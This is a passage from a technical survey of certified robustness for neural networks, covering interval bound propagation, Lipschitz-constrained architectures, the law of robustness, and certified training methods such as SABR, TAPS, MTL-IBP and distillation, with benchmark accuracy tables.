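For max(x, y) on the unit square, this simplifies to 1 − ReLU(1 − y′), where y′ is the output of the usual network for max. IBP then returns exactly [0, 1]. When both inputs lie between 0 and 0.5, capping at 1 has no effect, and IBP still returns [0, 1] instead of [0, 0.5].

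Engineers can also clip at a limit they want to enforce, which doesn't require knowing m and n. IBP then proves the limit at once, but the clip changes the network's behaviour wherever the original would have exceeded the limit. This suits a limit that applies to all inputs, such as the top speed of a motor, but doesn't help with image classification, where the correct class differs from one image to the next.

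The other remedy is to divide the input set into convex pieces that stay convex as they pass through the network. In the whisker example, three pieces suffice. One produces the triangle, and each of the others produces a segment along one of the axes. None of the three images has (1, 1) in its convex hull, and the smallest of the three lower bounds is exactly 1.

Tighter relaxations can require splitting a problem into far fewer cases. Mao and colleagues show that, for the maximum of d numbers computed by comparing them one after another, the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation needs no splitting. Branch and bound with DeepPoly needs 2ᵈ⁻¹ cases, which is 524,288 for 20 numbers.

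### Behaviours, encodings and cheap proofs

These theorems exclude particular encodings, but none excludes a robust behaviour itself. The excluded encodings are often the ones a person would write down first, such as two ReLUs for |x| or one hidden layer for a zigzag. If a continuous function satisfies a limit with some margin, there is a network that approximates the function and that IBP can certify.

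For functions of one variable, whether IBP bounds can be exact depends on whether the function changes direction, not on how smooth it is. A rise from 0 to 1 within a thousandth of a unit is no harder to bound than a gentle slope, but even the shallowest valley has no exact encoding. Smoothness matters in the general construction because it affects how fine a grid is used. If f has Lipschitz constant L in the maximum norm, a grid spacing of δ/(2L) is fine enough, which gives (2L/δ)ᵐ cells on a unit cube with m inputs. Doubling the steepness therefore multiplies the number of cells by 2ᵐ. This count applies to one construction, and nobody has shown that every construction needs as many cells.

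The theorems leave the most doubt about proofs that take little compute. IBP can produce such a proof only because someone has already arranged the network so that its intervals are tight, and Wang and colleagues' hardness result means that no fast method can arrange every network this way. The clipping remedy has the same problem more obviously, because it builds the answer into the network in advance.

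For capable models, the important question is how much larger a certifiable network has to be than the smallest network with the same behaviour. If the factor is modest, requiring certificates would mainly restrict how developers build and train their models. If it grows exponentially with the number of inputs, some behaviours would be impractical to certify even though a certifiable network exists in theory. The limit for one hidden layer is a step towards an answer, but it no longer holds once a second is added, and these theorems give no lower bound on size for deeper networks.

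## Theorems on networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

The radius of a Lipschitz certificate is the margin divided by L, an upper bound on how fast the margin can change. Developers who want large radii therefore try to keep L small over the whole input space. This seems to require smooth functions, and it excludes behaviours only if the limit restricts a network's decisions rather than just its scores.

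### Rescaling changes the scores and keeps the decisions

A classifier on the number line has score 1,000 · (1 − |x|) and assigns the positive class wherever the score is positive. Its Lipschitz constant is 1,000. At x = 0.4 the margin is 600, so the certified radius is 0.6. Dividing the score by 1,000 leaves every decision unchanged. It reduces the Lipschitz constant to 1 and the margin to 0.6, so the certified radius is still 0.6.

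Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that the same division works for every network with a finite Lipschitz constant. This includes all the usual feed-forward networks, but not those with standard attention layers. A cap of L = 1 therefore excludes no classifier whose Lipschitz constant is finite.

Béthune and colleagues also prove that if a gap separates two classes of inputs, some 1-Lipschitz function classifies all of them correctly and has a slope of exactly 1 almost everywhere. One such function is the signed distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Its certificates are exact, because the size of the score at each input equals the distance to the nearest input with a different decision. The boundary can be as jagged as the task requires. They trained one 1-Lipschitz network to reproduce a nearly fractal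 snowflake, and another to fit 99.96 per cent of randomly labelled images from CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. Fitting a jagged boundary doesn't make a network robust, though, since the boundary may pass very close to the inputs.

They blame the poor reputation of such networks partly on the training loss. The standard loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the scores of correctly classified inputs grow. An ordinary network can scale its scores up, but a 1-Lipschitz network can't, so it may misclassify some inputs to gain larger margins on others. Multiplying the scores by a large constant inside the loss largely prevents this. With a suitable constant, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2 per cent validation accuracy on CIFAR-10. With a very small constant, training instead maximises the average certified radius, with misclassified inputs counted as negative. The best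 function by that measure can misclassify almost half of the inputs even when the classes don't overlap.

No classifier can be robust at radius ε at two inputs of different classes that lie within 2ε of each other. On a finite set of inputs, this is the only restriction that certification with a global Lipschitz constant places on a classifier's decisions. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) compares global constants with local ones, which cover only the neighbourhood of one input. It shows that if local constants certify a classifier at radius ε on a finite set, another classifier makes the same decisions on that set and can be certified at the same radius with a single global constant. The new classifier assigns each point in space the class of the nearest input in the set, and its score is the signed distance to the decision boundary. Every input is more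 than ε from this boundary, because a point on the boundary is equally close to inputs of two classes, and those inputs are more than 2ε apart.

So in principle, a global Lipschitz bound does not reduce what can be certified, at least on a finite set of points. The new classifier may behave quite differently elsewhere, and Leino and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find such a network. They also note that an easily computed upper bound on its Lipschitz constant might be too loose to certify it.

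### How far apart image classes lie

Whether robustness must reduce accuracy on a real task depends first on whether images of different classes come within 2ε of each other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked this for four image collections in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, using the maximum norm and a brightness scale from 0 to 1. They measured the smallest distance between two training images with different labels, and between a test image and a training image with different labels.

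| Collection | Usual radius ε | Closest training pair | Closest test–training pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All of these distances exceed 2ε. For CIFAR-10, the closest training pair would allow a radius of 0.106, more than three times the usual one. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images. (In SVHN these amount to three of 73,257 training images.)

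Yang and colleagues then prove that whenever classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that is perfectly accurate and robust at radius r. It scores each class by the distance from the input to the nearest member of that class, divided by r, and chooses the class with the lowest score. At a correctly labelled image, the right class scores 0 and every other class scores at least 2. Moving the image by r changes each score by at most 1, so no other class can score lower than the right one. They state the theorem for local Lipschitz constants, but the distance to a class never changes by more than the input moves, so the same function also has a global Lipschitz constant of 1/r.

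The accuracy that robust networks lose on these benchmarks therefore can't come from overlapping classes, but it may come from the difficulty of learning. The classifier in the proof measures distances to all members of each class, including images that nobody has collected. Huster, Chiang and Chadha built a similar function from a finite dataset in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) and expected it to generalise poorly.

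*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) gives a family of tasks where perfect accuracy is easy to learn but robustness is hard. The sign of one input feature reveals the label, but a small change to the input can flip that sign. The other features are robust and also determine the label, through a rule that differs from task to task. A learner can reach perfect accuracy by using the fragile feature alone. A perfectly robust classifier exists, but finding it requires learning the rule. With 20 two-valued robust features and an arbitrary rule, there are about a million cases to learn, and 60,000 examples would leave most of them unknown.

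The experiments by Yang and colleagues also suggest a learning problem. The most robust training methods they tested produced networks that did much better on training images than on test images. Adding dropout, a standard remedy that randomly switches off neurons during training, narrowed this gap for two of the methods. More data also helps, but doubling the CIFAR-10 training set added only about 5 per cent to certified accuracy in a measurement cited by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) in *Lipschitz Thinking*.

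### ReLU networks with a layer-by-layer limit

The existence theorems assume that the function's Lipschitz constant is known. In practice, developers bound it by multiplying the constants of the layers, and they usually keep the product small by limiting each layer's norm (the Lipschitz constant of its affine step) to 1. This limit restricts which functions a network can compute.

Huster and colleagues demonstrate the problem with |x|. Its true Lipschitz constant is 1, but the usual encoding, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has a layer product of 2 in the maximum norm. They prove that no ReLU network can do better, whatever its depth. Their proof follows the slope of the output along a line and defines its variability as

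I = total change in slope + size of the slope at the far left + size of the slope at the far right.

A straight line of slope 1 has I = 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, because its slope never changes and has absolute value 1 at both ends. A weighted sum of neurons has I no larger than the largest I among them times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and ReLU never increases I. A network whose layer norms multiply to k therefore has I ≤ 2k. The slope of |x| changes from −1 to 1, so |x| has I = 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, and a network that computes it must have k ≥ 2.

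Every further turn in the function makes the bound worse. In the example of nine points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, two hidden layers let interval bound propagation (IBP) certify a radius of 0.5. If the scores at these points alternate between m and −m, the slope must alternate between at least m and at most −m across the eight gaps. That gives I ≥ 16m and k ≥ 8m, so although extra depth helped IBP here, the product rule can't certify all nine points at a radius above 1/8 at any depth. A zigzag function is robust at these points at every radius below 1.

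Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, explain the Euclidean version of the problem through the gradient, the vector of slopes of the output with respect to each input. Training software computes the gradient by working backwards from the output, multiplying by one layer at a time. If every layer has norm at most 1, no multiplication can lengthen the gradient. A function whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, such as |x|, therefore needs every layer to preserve that length, a property called gradient-norm preservation. ReLU removes the part of the gradient that passes through any neuron that is off, so it preserves the full length only if every neuron that matters is on, and then the network is linear.

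Anil and colleagues prove this for every activation function that acts on one neuron at a time and never decreases. They also saw a milder form of it in training. When they trained networks on handwritten digits with a Lipschitz constant of at most 10, the steepest slopes in the ReLU network were only about 8. Under tight limits, some ReLU neurons stayed on for all the training images and so acted linearly on them.

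### Sorting activations and residual layers

Their remedy, GroupSort, divides the neurons of a layer into groups and sorts the values within each group. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so the gradient keeps its length. With groups of two, GroupSort is called MaxMin and maps a pair (a, b) to (max(a, b), min(a, b)). For inputs x and −x, the first output is |x|, and the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is 1 in the maximum norm.

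The same trick also lowers the layer product for max(x, y), from 4 with the ReLU encoding to 1, because one MaxMin step on x and y gives the maximum directly. The certified radius for the claim that the output stays below 1.2 rises from 0.175 to 0.7, which is enough to cover the unit square.

Anil and colleagues prove that MaxMin networks with suitable limits on their weights can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set. They use a variant of the classical Stone–Weierstrass approximation theorem, so it is enough to show that the networks have two properties. First, they can match any two values that a 1-Lipschitz function could take at two points. Second, any two of them can be combined into a network that runs both side by side and outputs the larger or smaller of their values through a final sorting step. The proof limits the sum of absolute weights entering each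 neuron after the first layer. They left open whether the result still holds when every layer instead has a Euclidean norm of at most 1, which is easier to train.

ReLU can also work if the architecture changes. A residual layer adds its input to its output, and |x| = x + 2ReLU(−x) has this form. Multiplying and adding the Lipschitz constants of the parts gives a bound of 1 + 2 = 3, but the true constant is 1, because the slopes 1 and −2 sum to −1 when the ReLU is on. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, show that residual ReLU networks of this kind can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. For functions with several outputs, Anil and colleagues have a result in the maximum norm, while Brau and colleagues describe the general case as unknown.

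### Boolean functions under the maximum norm

Preserving the gradient isn't always enough. In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) study inputs made of d zeros and ones. Any two different inputs are 1 apart in the maximum norm, so for every dataset of such inputs, some 1-Lipschitz classifier achieves a certified radius of 1/2. But they prove that for basic logical functions such as AND, OR and majority, there are datasets on which a network with norm-limited affine layers and activations that act on single neurons can't achieve a certified radius above 1/(2d). With d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, that limit is about 0.0006.

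For OR, which is 0 only when every input is 0, the reason is easy to follow:

1. Each neuron in the first layer has weights whose sizes add up to at most 1. If the inputs switch from 0 to 1 separately, one at a time, the d resulting changes in that neuron also add up to at most 1.
2. Activations can't enlarge these changes, and each later layer takes a weighted combination with total weight at most 1. The d changes in the final score therefore still add up to at most 1.
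3. At least one of the switches changes the score by no more than 1/d, although every one of them should change the answer. The boundary has to fit between those two scores, so at least one of the two inputs has a margin of at most 1/(2d).

This argument covers all 1-Lipschitz activations on single neurons, including |x|, which preserves the gradient. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these networks are limited because they can't compute order statistics, such as the largest or the median of several numbers. MaxMin can sort only two numbers at a time. Approximating the largest of 784 numbers this way takes at least 11 layers, and representing every Boolean function takes a depth proportional to d. An earlier design, in which each neuron outputs the maximum-norm distance between its input and a stored point, doesn't need this depth. Zhang and colleagues show that one such neuron can compute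 the maximum of all its inputs, and that two layers can represent any Boolean function. Their architecture, SortNet, generalises both this design and GroupSort.

A layer-by-layer Lipschitz limit can therefore disfavour functions as simple as OR. The disadvantage also depends on the architecture, since a different 1-Lipschitz architecture computes OR with a radius of 1/2.

### The law of robustness

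Even with an ideal architecture, smoothness can require a larger network. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) prove that, under some conditions, a network with p parameters that fits n noisy data points in d dimensions must have a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of at least order √(nd/p).

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions, such as the uniform distribution on a sphere of radius 1. It means that a function with Lipschitz constant L takes nearly the same value at almost all inputs:

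P(|f(x) − average of f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)),

where c is a constant that doesn't grow with d. Suppose the labels are coin flips, −1 or 1, and fix one function f before drawing the data. The average of f is at least 1 away from one of the two labels. By isoperimetry, f can take that value only with a probability of about exp(−d/L²), leaving out constant factors. Around half of the n points carry that label, so the probability that f fits all of them is about exp(−nd/L²).

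A network can choose among many functions. With p parameters of limited size and precision there are roughly exp(p) of them, leaving out logarithmic factors. The probability that at least one fits the data is then at most

exp(p) · exp(−nd/L²) = exp(p − nd/L²).

This is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to L ≥ √(nd/p).

For example, take 50,000 training points with 3,072 numbers each, the size of CIFAR-10, scaled so that every point has length 1. Then nd is about 154 million. The formula gives L ≈ 55 with 50,000 parameters (one per data point), L ≈ 10 with 1.54 million, and L ≈ 1 with 154 million. A score of 1 then allows a certified radius of about 0.02, 0.1 or 1, respectively. For comparison, two random points are typically 1.4 apart. Making the radius ten times larger takes a hundred times as many parameters.

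These figures show how the bound scales and are not guarantees. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates the theorem with explicit constants, including a factor of at most 1/512, which alone would reduce the 55 to about 0.1 if c = 1.

The scaling can't be improved much, because Bubeck and Sellke describe functions that nearly achieve it. To get L of order 1, they place a smooth bump on each data point, with its label as the height. Storing the points and labels takes n(d + 1) numbers. A smaller network can store each point in p/n dimensions, but this brings the points closer together and makes the bumps steeper by a factor of about √(nd/p).

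### Smooth and simple functions

In the CIFAR-sized example, the function with 50,000 parameters has a much shorter description than the one with 154 million, but is much steeper. Smoothness and simplicity are therefore different properties, and requiring one can work against the other. They also differ under IBP, which can exactly bound even a very steep ramp written with two ReLUs.

The law depends on noise in the labels. If the label were the sign of an image's first pixel, a linear function with one nonzero weight would fit any number of images with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Large models are necessary only when a network fits its data more closely than the predictable part of the labels allows, which means memorising irregular cases. Stopping training before that point avoids the conclusion, but distilling a large network into a small one can weaken it only by a logarithmic factor. The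 other main condition is isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves versions of the law for more general input distributions, still with noisy labels.

Bubeck and Sellke compare their law with experiments on MNIST, in a discussion they call highly speculative. They replace d with an effective dimension of 15 to 150, because real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests. The law then predicts that a robust network needs 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, adversarially trained networks became robust at between 200,000 and 3 million. For ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, whereas robustly trained networks at the time had at most about a billion. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) have since trained 1-Lipschitz networks with one to two billion parameters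 and found that certified accuracy was still improving with size. This fits the prediction but doesn't test it, because larger networks often perform better for other reasons.

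## Training the same network with looser and tighter bounds

Theorems about encodings establish which certifiable networks exist, but developers can use only the ones that training produces. For several years, the loosest method in common use, interval bound propagation (IBP), produced the networks with the highest certified accuracy. This was unexpected because tighter relaxations usually certify more networks, so training with them ought to give better results. Jovanović and colleagues called this the paradox of certified training and measured it in a controlled comparison in 2021.

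### One network, five relaxations

They trained a small convolutional network (which applies the same filters at every position in an image) on MNIST at radius 0.3, using a different relaxation in the loss each time. They then certified each trained network with the relaxation used to train it.

The five relaxations were IBP, CROWN, DeepZ (a zonotope method) and two hybrids, hBox and CROWN-IBP. hBox tracks linear dependence between neurons, as zonotopes do, but gives each unstable neuron a plain interval. CROWN-IBP uses IBP inside the network and CROWN's backsubstitution only for the final scores.

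To measure tightness, they applied all five relaxations to one network with ordinary training and plotted the share of images each could certify as the radius grew. The tightness score is the area under that curve, so a higher score means a tighter relaxation.

| Relaxation | Tightness score | Certified accuracy after training with it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 |
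| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 |

The three tightest relaxations gave the three worst results. Jovanović and colleagues repeated the comparison on other image collections and with a fully connected network, and IBP came first in five of six settings. In the sixth, which used the fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing photographs, CROWN-IBP narrowly beat IBP, by 41.1 per cent to 40.4.

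They also proved that this could not happen with perfect training. Let CR(θ, ε, r) be the share of images that relaxation r certifies at radius ε for a network with weights θ. If r₁ is strictly tighter than r₂, then

max over θ of CR(θ, ε, r₁) ≥ max over θ of CR(θ, ε, r₂).

The proof starts with the weights that are best for r₂. With those weights, r₁ certifies every image that r₂ does, so the best weights for r₁ must do at least as well.

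hBox is strictly tighter than IBP. Certifying the IBP-trained network with hBox would therefore give at least 86.8 per cent, but training with hBox reached only 83.7. With the fully connected network the shortfall was 17 points (57.0 per cent against 74.0). In both cases better weights for hBox existed, and training with hBox missed them.

### Jumps and bends in the loss

Networks learn by gradient descent, which computes how the loss changes with each weight and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This works only if the slope at the current weights is a good guide to how the loss changes further away. Jovanović and colleagues identify two properties of tighter relaxations that make the slope a poor guide.

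The first is discontinuity, which can be seen in a network with one neuron and one adjustable weight w that computes ReLU(x + w) + 1 for x between −1 and 1. For every w between −1 and 1, the true minimum output is 1, and IBP finds it exactly. CROWN uses one of two lower lines for the unstable neuron and switches between them at w = 0. For w at or below 0, it uses ReLU(v) ≥ 0, which gives a lower bound of 1. For w just above 0, it uses ReLU(v) ≥ v, and the lower bound drops to w.

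Suppose training starts at w = 0.1, where this bound is 0.1, and the goal is to raise it. Reducing w to 0 would make the bound jump to 1. But the slope at w = 0.1 is +1, so gradient descent increases w instead, and w must reach 1 to give the same bound. hBox also has jumps, because it switches from a plain interval to an exact formula as soon as a neuron becomes stable.

The second property is sensitivity, which measures how sharply the bounds can bend as the weights change. For ReLU(x + w), the incoming value lies between l = w − 1 and u = w + 1. DeepZ multiplies by the slope λ = u/(u − l) = (w + 1)/2, so its lower bound is

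λl = (w + 1)(w − 1)/2 = (w² − 1)/2.

IBP's bounds for the same neuron are 0 and w + 1, which are straight lines in w. DeepZ's lower bound is a parabola with its lowest point at w = 0, so training to raise it increases w if w starts above 0 and decreases w if it starts below.

Every further layer combines many such expressions. Jovanović and colleagues write the output bounds as a ratio of two polynomials in the size of a change to the first layer's weights, and calculate the maximum degree. With three affine layers and 100 neurons per layer, the maximum is 60,000 for DeepZ and CROWN, while for IBP and hBox it is 1 at any depth. Functions of high degree can have many dips in which gradient descent gets stuck, though the actual loss may be much simpler than this worst case.

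Of the five relaxations, only IBP has neither jumps nor high sensitivity. hBox has jumps, DeepZ has high sensitivity, and CROWN and CROWN-IBP have both.

One alternative explanation is that looseness itself helps training. Jovanović and colleagues tested this by widening every IBP interval by ω on each side before each ReLU. Certified accuracy on MNIST fell from 85.4 per cent at ω = 0.01 to 80.0 at ω = 1 and 45.4 at ω = 3.

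They then let the widening jump between 0 and ω as the interval's limits changed, which made the bounds tighter on average but discontinuous. This version beat the constant widening when there were few jumps, by 78.3 per cent to 73.4 at ω = 2. With a thousand times as many, it did much worse, at 57.0 per cent against 80.0 at ω = 1. This is the comparison's best evidence for their explanation, because it varies looseness and jumps within a single method.

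Their attempts to repair the tighter relaxations were less successful, and none of the modified relaxations beat IBP. For example, making CROWN always use the same lower line removed the jumps at the old switching point but created new ones elsewhere. Removing those too made the bounds much looser.

### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and dips are the problem, removing them should let tighter relaxations win. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested this by replacing the loss at the current weights with its average over random nearby weights:

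L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + e), where each component of e is normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

Under mild conditions, the averaged loss provably has no jumps and has shallower local dips. In the one-neuron example with σ = 0.25, averaging changes the slope of CROWN's lower bound at w = 0.1 from +1 to about −0.8, so gradient descent moves w towards the higher bound. On a small trained network, smoothing with σ = 0.000001 left a bad dip in place, σ = 0.00005 removed it, and σ = 0.0005 made the loss almost flat.

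The exact average is too expensive to compute, so Balauca and colleagues estimated it in two ways. The first, PGPE, draws 128 random changes to the weights and evaluates the loss after adding each one and after subtracting it. The differences show which directions lower the average loss. They used this on a small three-layer network and certified every result with the same complete verifier, so the scores no longer depended on how tight the training relaxation was. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent. (They call CROWN by its other name, DeepPoly.)

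| Setting | IBP, ordinary gradients | CROWN, ordinary gradients | IBP, smoothed | CROWN, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23 | 90.04 | 87.02 | 91.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23 | 66.69 | 74.00 | 74.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69 | 36.72 | 34.09 | 38.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72 | 22.97 | 21.75 | 22.19 |

With ordinary gradients the paradox appears in all four settings, and with PGPE smoothing CROWN beats IBP in all four. But part of the reversal happens because PGPE makes IBP worse. At CIFAR-10's larger radius, CROWN's result also fell slightly, so the reversal there is due entirely to IBP's decline. Smoothed CROWN beats IBP trained with ordinary gradients only at the two smaller radii. The starting points also differed, because the PGPE runs began from an adversarially trained network. Balauca and colleagues attribute PGPE's weakness partly to its using too few random directions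 to represent the slope in a network with many thousands of weights.

PGPE needs only the value of the loss, not its gradient, so it also works with relaxations that can't be used in ordinary training. One of these is α-CROWN, which adjusts CROWN's lower lines to tighten the bounds. On a very small network for MNIST at radius 0.1, α-CROWN with PGPE reached 85.15 per cent certified accuracy, compared with 85.00 for CROWN with PGPE and 82.46 for ordinary IBP training.

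The second estimate, randomised gradient smoothing (RGS), averages the gradients at two randomly shifted sets of weights. It only doubles the computation needed to train with CROWN, so Balauca and colleagues could use it on five-layer networks. On the larger of these, trained for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN with RGS reached 72.64 per cent standard accuracy and 59.34 per cent certified accuracy. The best IBP-based method they tested on that network, MTL-IBP, reached 70.60 and 56.36 per cent.

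RGS is a weaker test of the explanation, though, because averaged gradients can miss a jump. In the one-neuron example, the slope is 0 on one side of the jump and 1 on the other, so their average is never negative and RGS never detects that reducing w would help.

In one of their experiments, CROWN didn't need smoothing. On the smaller five-layer network at 2/255, ordinary training reached 53.16 per cent certified accuracy with CROWN and 45.36 per cent with IBP. RGS added less than two points to CROWN's result. So at small radii, the paradox can disappear with a deeper network and a strong verifier.

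### Training on losses that are not bounds

Most of the progress since 2021 has come from a different approach, which keeps IBP's well-behaved loss but uses less of it. To compare the methods, let mᵢ be the score of rival class i minus the score of the correct class. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, is

L = ln(1 + Σ exp(mᵢ)).

Adversarial training minimises L_adv, the value of this loss at an attacked image x_adv. IBP training minimises L_IBP, which uses IBP's upper bounds on the mᵢ over the whole input set.

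SABR, which Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, introduced, applies IBP to a small box inside the input set. An attack finds a damaging image, and the method places a box of radius τ = λε around it, moving the centre slightly if part of the box would otherwise fall outside the set. With x′ as the centre, the loss is

L_SABR = L_IBP computed on the box of radius τ around x′.

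Shrinking the box tightens the bounds more than proportionally. Suppose a ReLU neuron's incoming interval is centred on −1. With a half-width of 0.5, the neuron is always off and its output interval has width 0. With a half-width of 2, the incoming interval is [−3, 1] and the output interval is [0, 1]. Müller and colleagues prove that, on average, the output width grows superlinearly with the incoming width whenever negative centres are more common than positive ones, which they found to be typical of trained networks.

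TAPS, which Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, introduced, divides the network into two parts. IBP carries the input set through the first part and produces a box B of intermediate values. An attack then searches B for the values that do most damage in the second part:

L_TAPS = ln(1 + Σ exp(max over z in B of mᵢ(z))).

IBP makes B too large, while the attack may miss the worst point in it, so the two errors partly cancel. TAPS runs a separate attack for each rival class. An attack doesn't provide a gradient for the limits of B, so TAPS uses an artificial one, which is largest when the point the attack finds lies on a limit and shrinks to zero as that point approaches the middle of the interval.

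The simplest method is MTL-IBP, from De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*. It takes a weighted average of the two losses:

L_MTL = (1 − α) L_adv + α L_IBP.

Their closely related CC-IBP averages the score differences first and then computes the loss once.

None of these losses is a sound upper bound on the true worst-case loss. In the small network from the introduction, the rival's score minus the correct class's score is at most −0.3, but its IBP bound is 0.6. The true worst-case loss is 0.55, and the IBP loss is 1.04. With α = 0.1, the MTL-IBP loss is 0.60 if the attack finds the true worst case. If the attack finds only a difference of −0.8, the MTL-IBP loss is 0.44, which is below the true worst-case loss.

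The final certificate is still sound because a verifier checks the finished network. A misleading training loss can only reduce the number of images certified. These methods therefore depend on strong verifiers such as branch and bound, which can certify the small network above even though IBP can't.

Training with a closer estimate of the worst-case loss sometimes improves results, but not always. In their work on TAPS, Mao and colleagues found that, on a small network, SABR reduced IBP's average error in estimating the worst-case loss by a factor of six, TAPS reduced it by a further factor of five, and accuracy improved each time. But De Palma and colleagues varied α over a wide range and found that a closer estimate did not necessarily give a better combination of standard and certified accuracy. A plausible reason is that training on the exact worst-case loss would encourage only robustness,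 and the network also has to be easy to verify. Being able to adjust the loss continuously from pure attack to pure IBP, a property they call expressivity, mattered more in their experiments.

Full IBP training goes too far in the other direction. Mao and colleagues found that it raises propagation tightness further than robustness generally requires.

### Learning from a network that can't be certified

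Two methods from 2026 add distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same architecture, and an IBP term keeps the student certifiable as it learns.

De Palma's CC-Dist trains a student network with the CC-IBP loss plus a penalty for differences between its values just before the last layer and those of a teacher network. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this raised standard accuracy from 79.83 to 81.59 per cent and certified accuracy from 63.51 to 64.43 per cent, averaged over six training runs. At 8/255, standard accuracy rose by about one point, but the change in certified accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

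AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, compares outputs instead:

L = (1 − α) KL(P_teacher(x) ‖ P_student(x_adv)) + α L_IBP.

The KL term measures how far the student's class probabilities on the attacked image are from the teacher's on the original. This gives the student a finite target. If the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two classes, the KL term is lowest when the student's scores differ by ln 9, or about 2.2, whereas cross-entropy with an ordinary label keeps falling as the difference grows. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT reached 79.21 per cent standard and 65.08 per cent certified accuracy. The IBP baseline in *CTBENCH* (2024), which retrained older methods under common conditions, reached 67.49 and 55.99 per cent.

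The teachers are almost impossible to certify. At 2/255, De Palma's verifier certified 1.2 per cent of the first 500 test images for the teacher and 64.4 per cent for the student. The student still achieved much of the teacher's standard accuracy, at 81.55 per cent compared with 88.23. At 8/255 the accuracy gap was far larger, with 55.13 per cent for the student and 78.16 for the teacher.

### How much has accuracy really improved?

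Each of these methods has settings that trade standard accuracy against certified accuracy, and a published result usually gives only one point on that trade-off. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) compared methods over the whole trade-off. They gave each method 300 training runs per benchmark, let an automatic search choose the settings, and kept every result that no other run of the same method beat on both measures.

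Retuning made older methods perform better than their published results. In *CTBENCH*, MTL-IBP led CROWN-IBP at 2/255 by 11.2 points of standard accuracy and 7.3 points of certified accuracy before retuning, but comparable settings differed by only 3.5 and 3.6 points afterwards. At 8/255, retuned IBP and MTL-IBP had practically the same certified accuracy, and all the methods performed similarly over the whole trade-off between standard and certified accuracy. At the smaller radii, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in certified accuracy stayed at about 8.5 points on CIFAR-10 and grew from 7.9 to 9.1 points on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small training photographs in 200 classes.

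The table gives standard and certified accuracy, in per cent, for seven-layer ReLU networks. Each retuned row shows one setting from Kaulen and colleagues' search.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, *CTBENCH* | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| IBP, retuned | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP, retuned | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
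| SABR, retuned | 80.15 / 64.44 | 56.06 / 34.26 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |
| CC-Dist | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

Kaulen and colleagues found that repeating the same training run could change the results by about half a point, so AD-CERT's lead over retuned MTL-IBP at 2/255 is barely distinguishable from noise. On Tiny ImageNet, retuned MTL-IBP has the higher certified accuracy. The choice between the two distillation methods also depends on tuning. When Melis and colleagues reran CC-Dist with their own teacher and settings, its certified accuracy at 2/255 was only 59.80 per cent.

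All the retuned figures are probably somewhat too high for new images, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the common practice of choosing settings by their results on the test images. When they chose settings on separate images instead, every method did worse at 2/255.

At 2/255, the best methods still beat retuned IBP by about ten points of standard accuracy and nine of certified accuracy. Certified accuracy has hardly changed at 8/255.

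### Optimisation and certifiability

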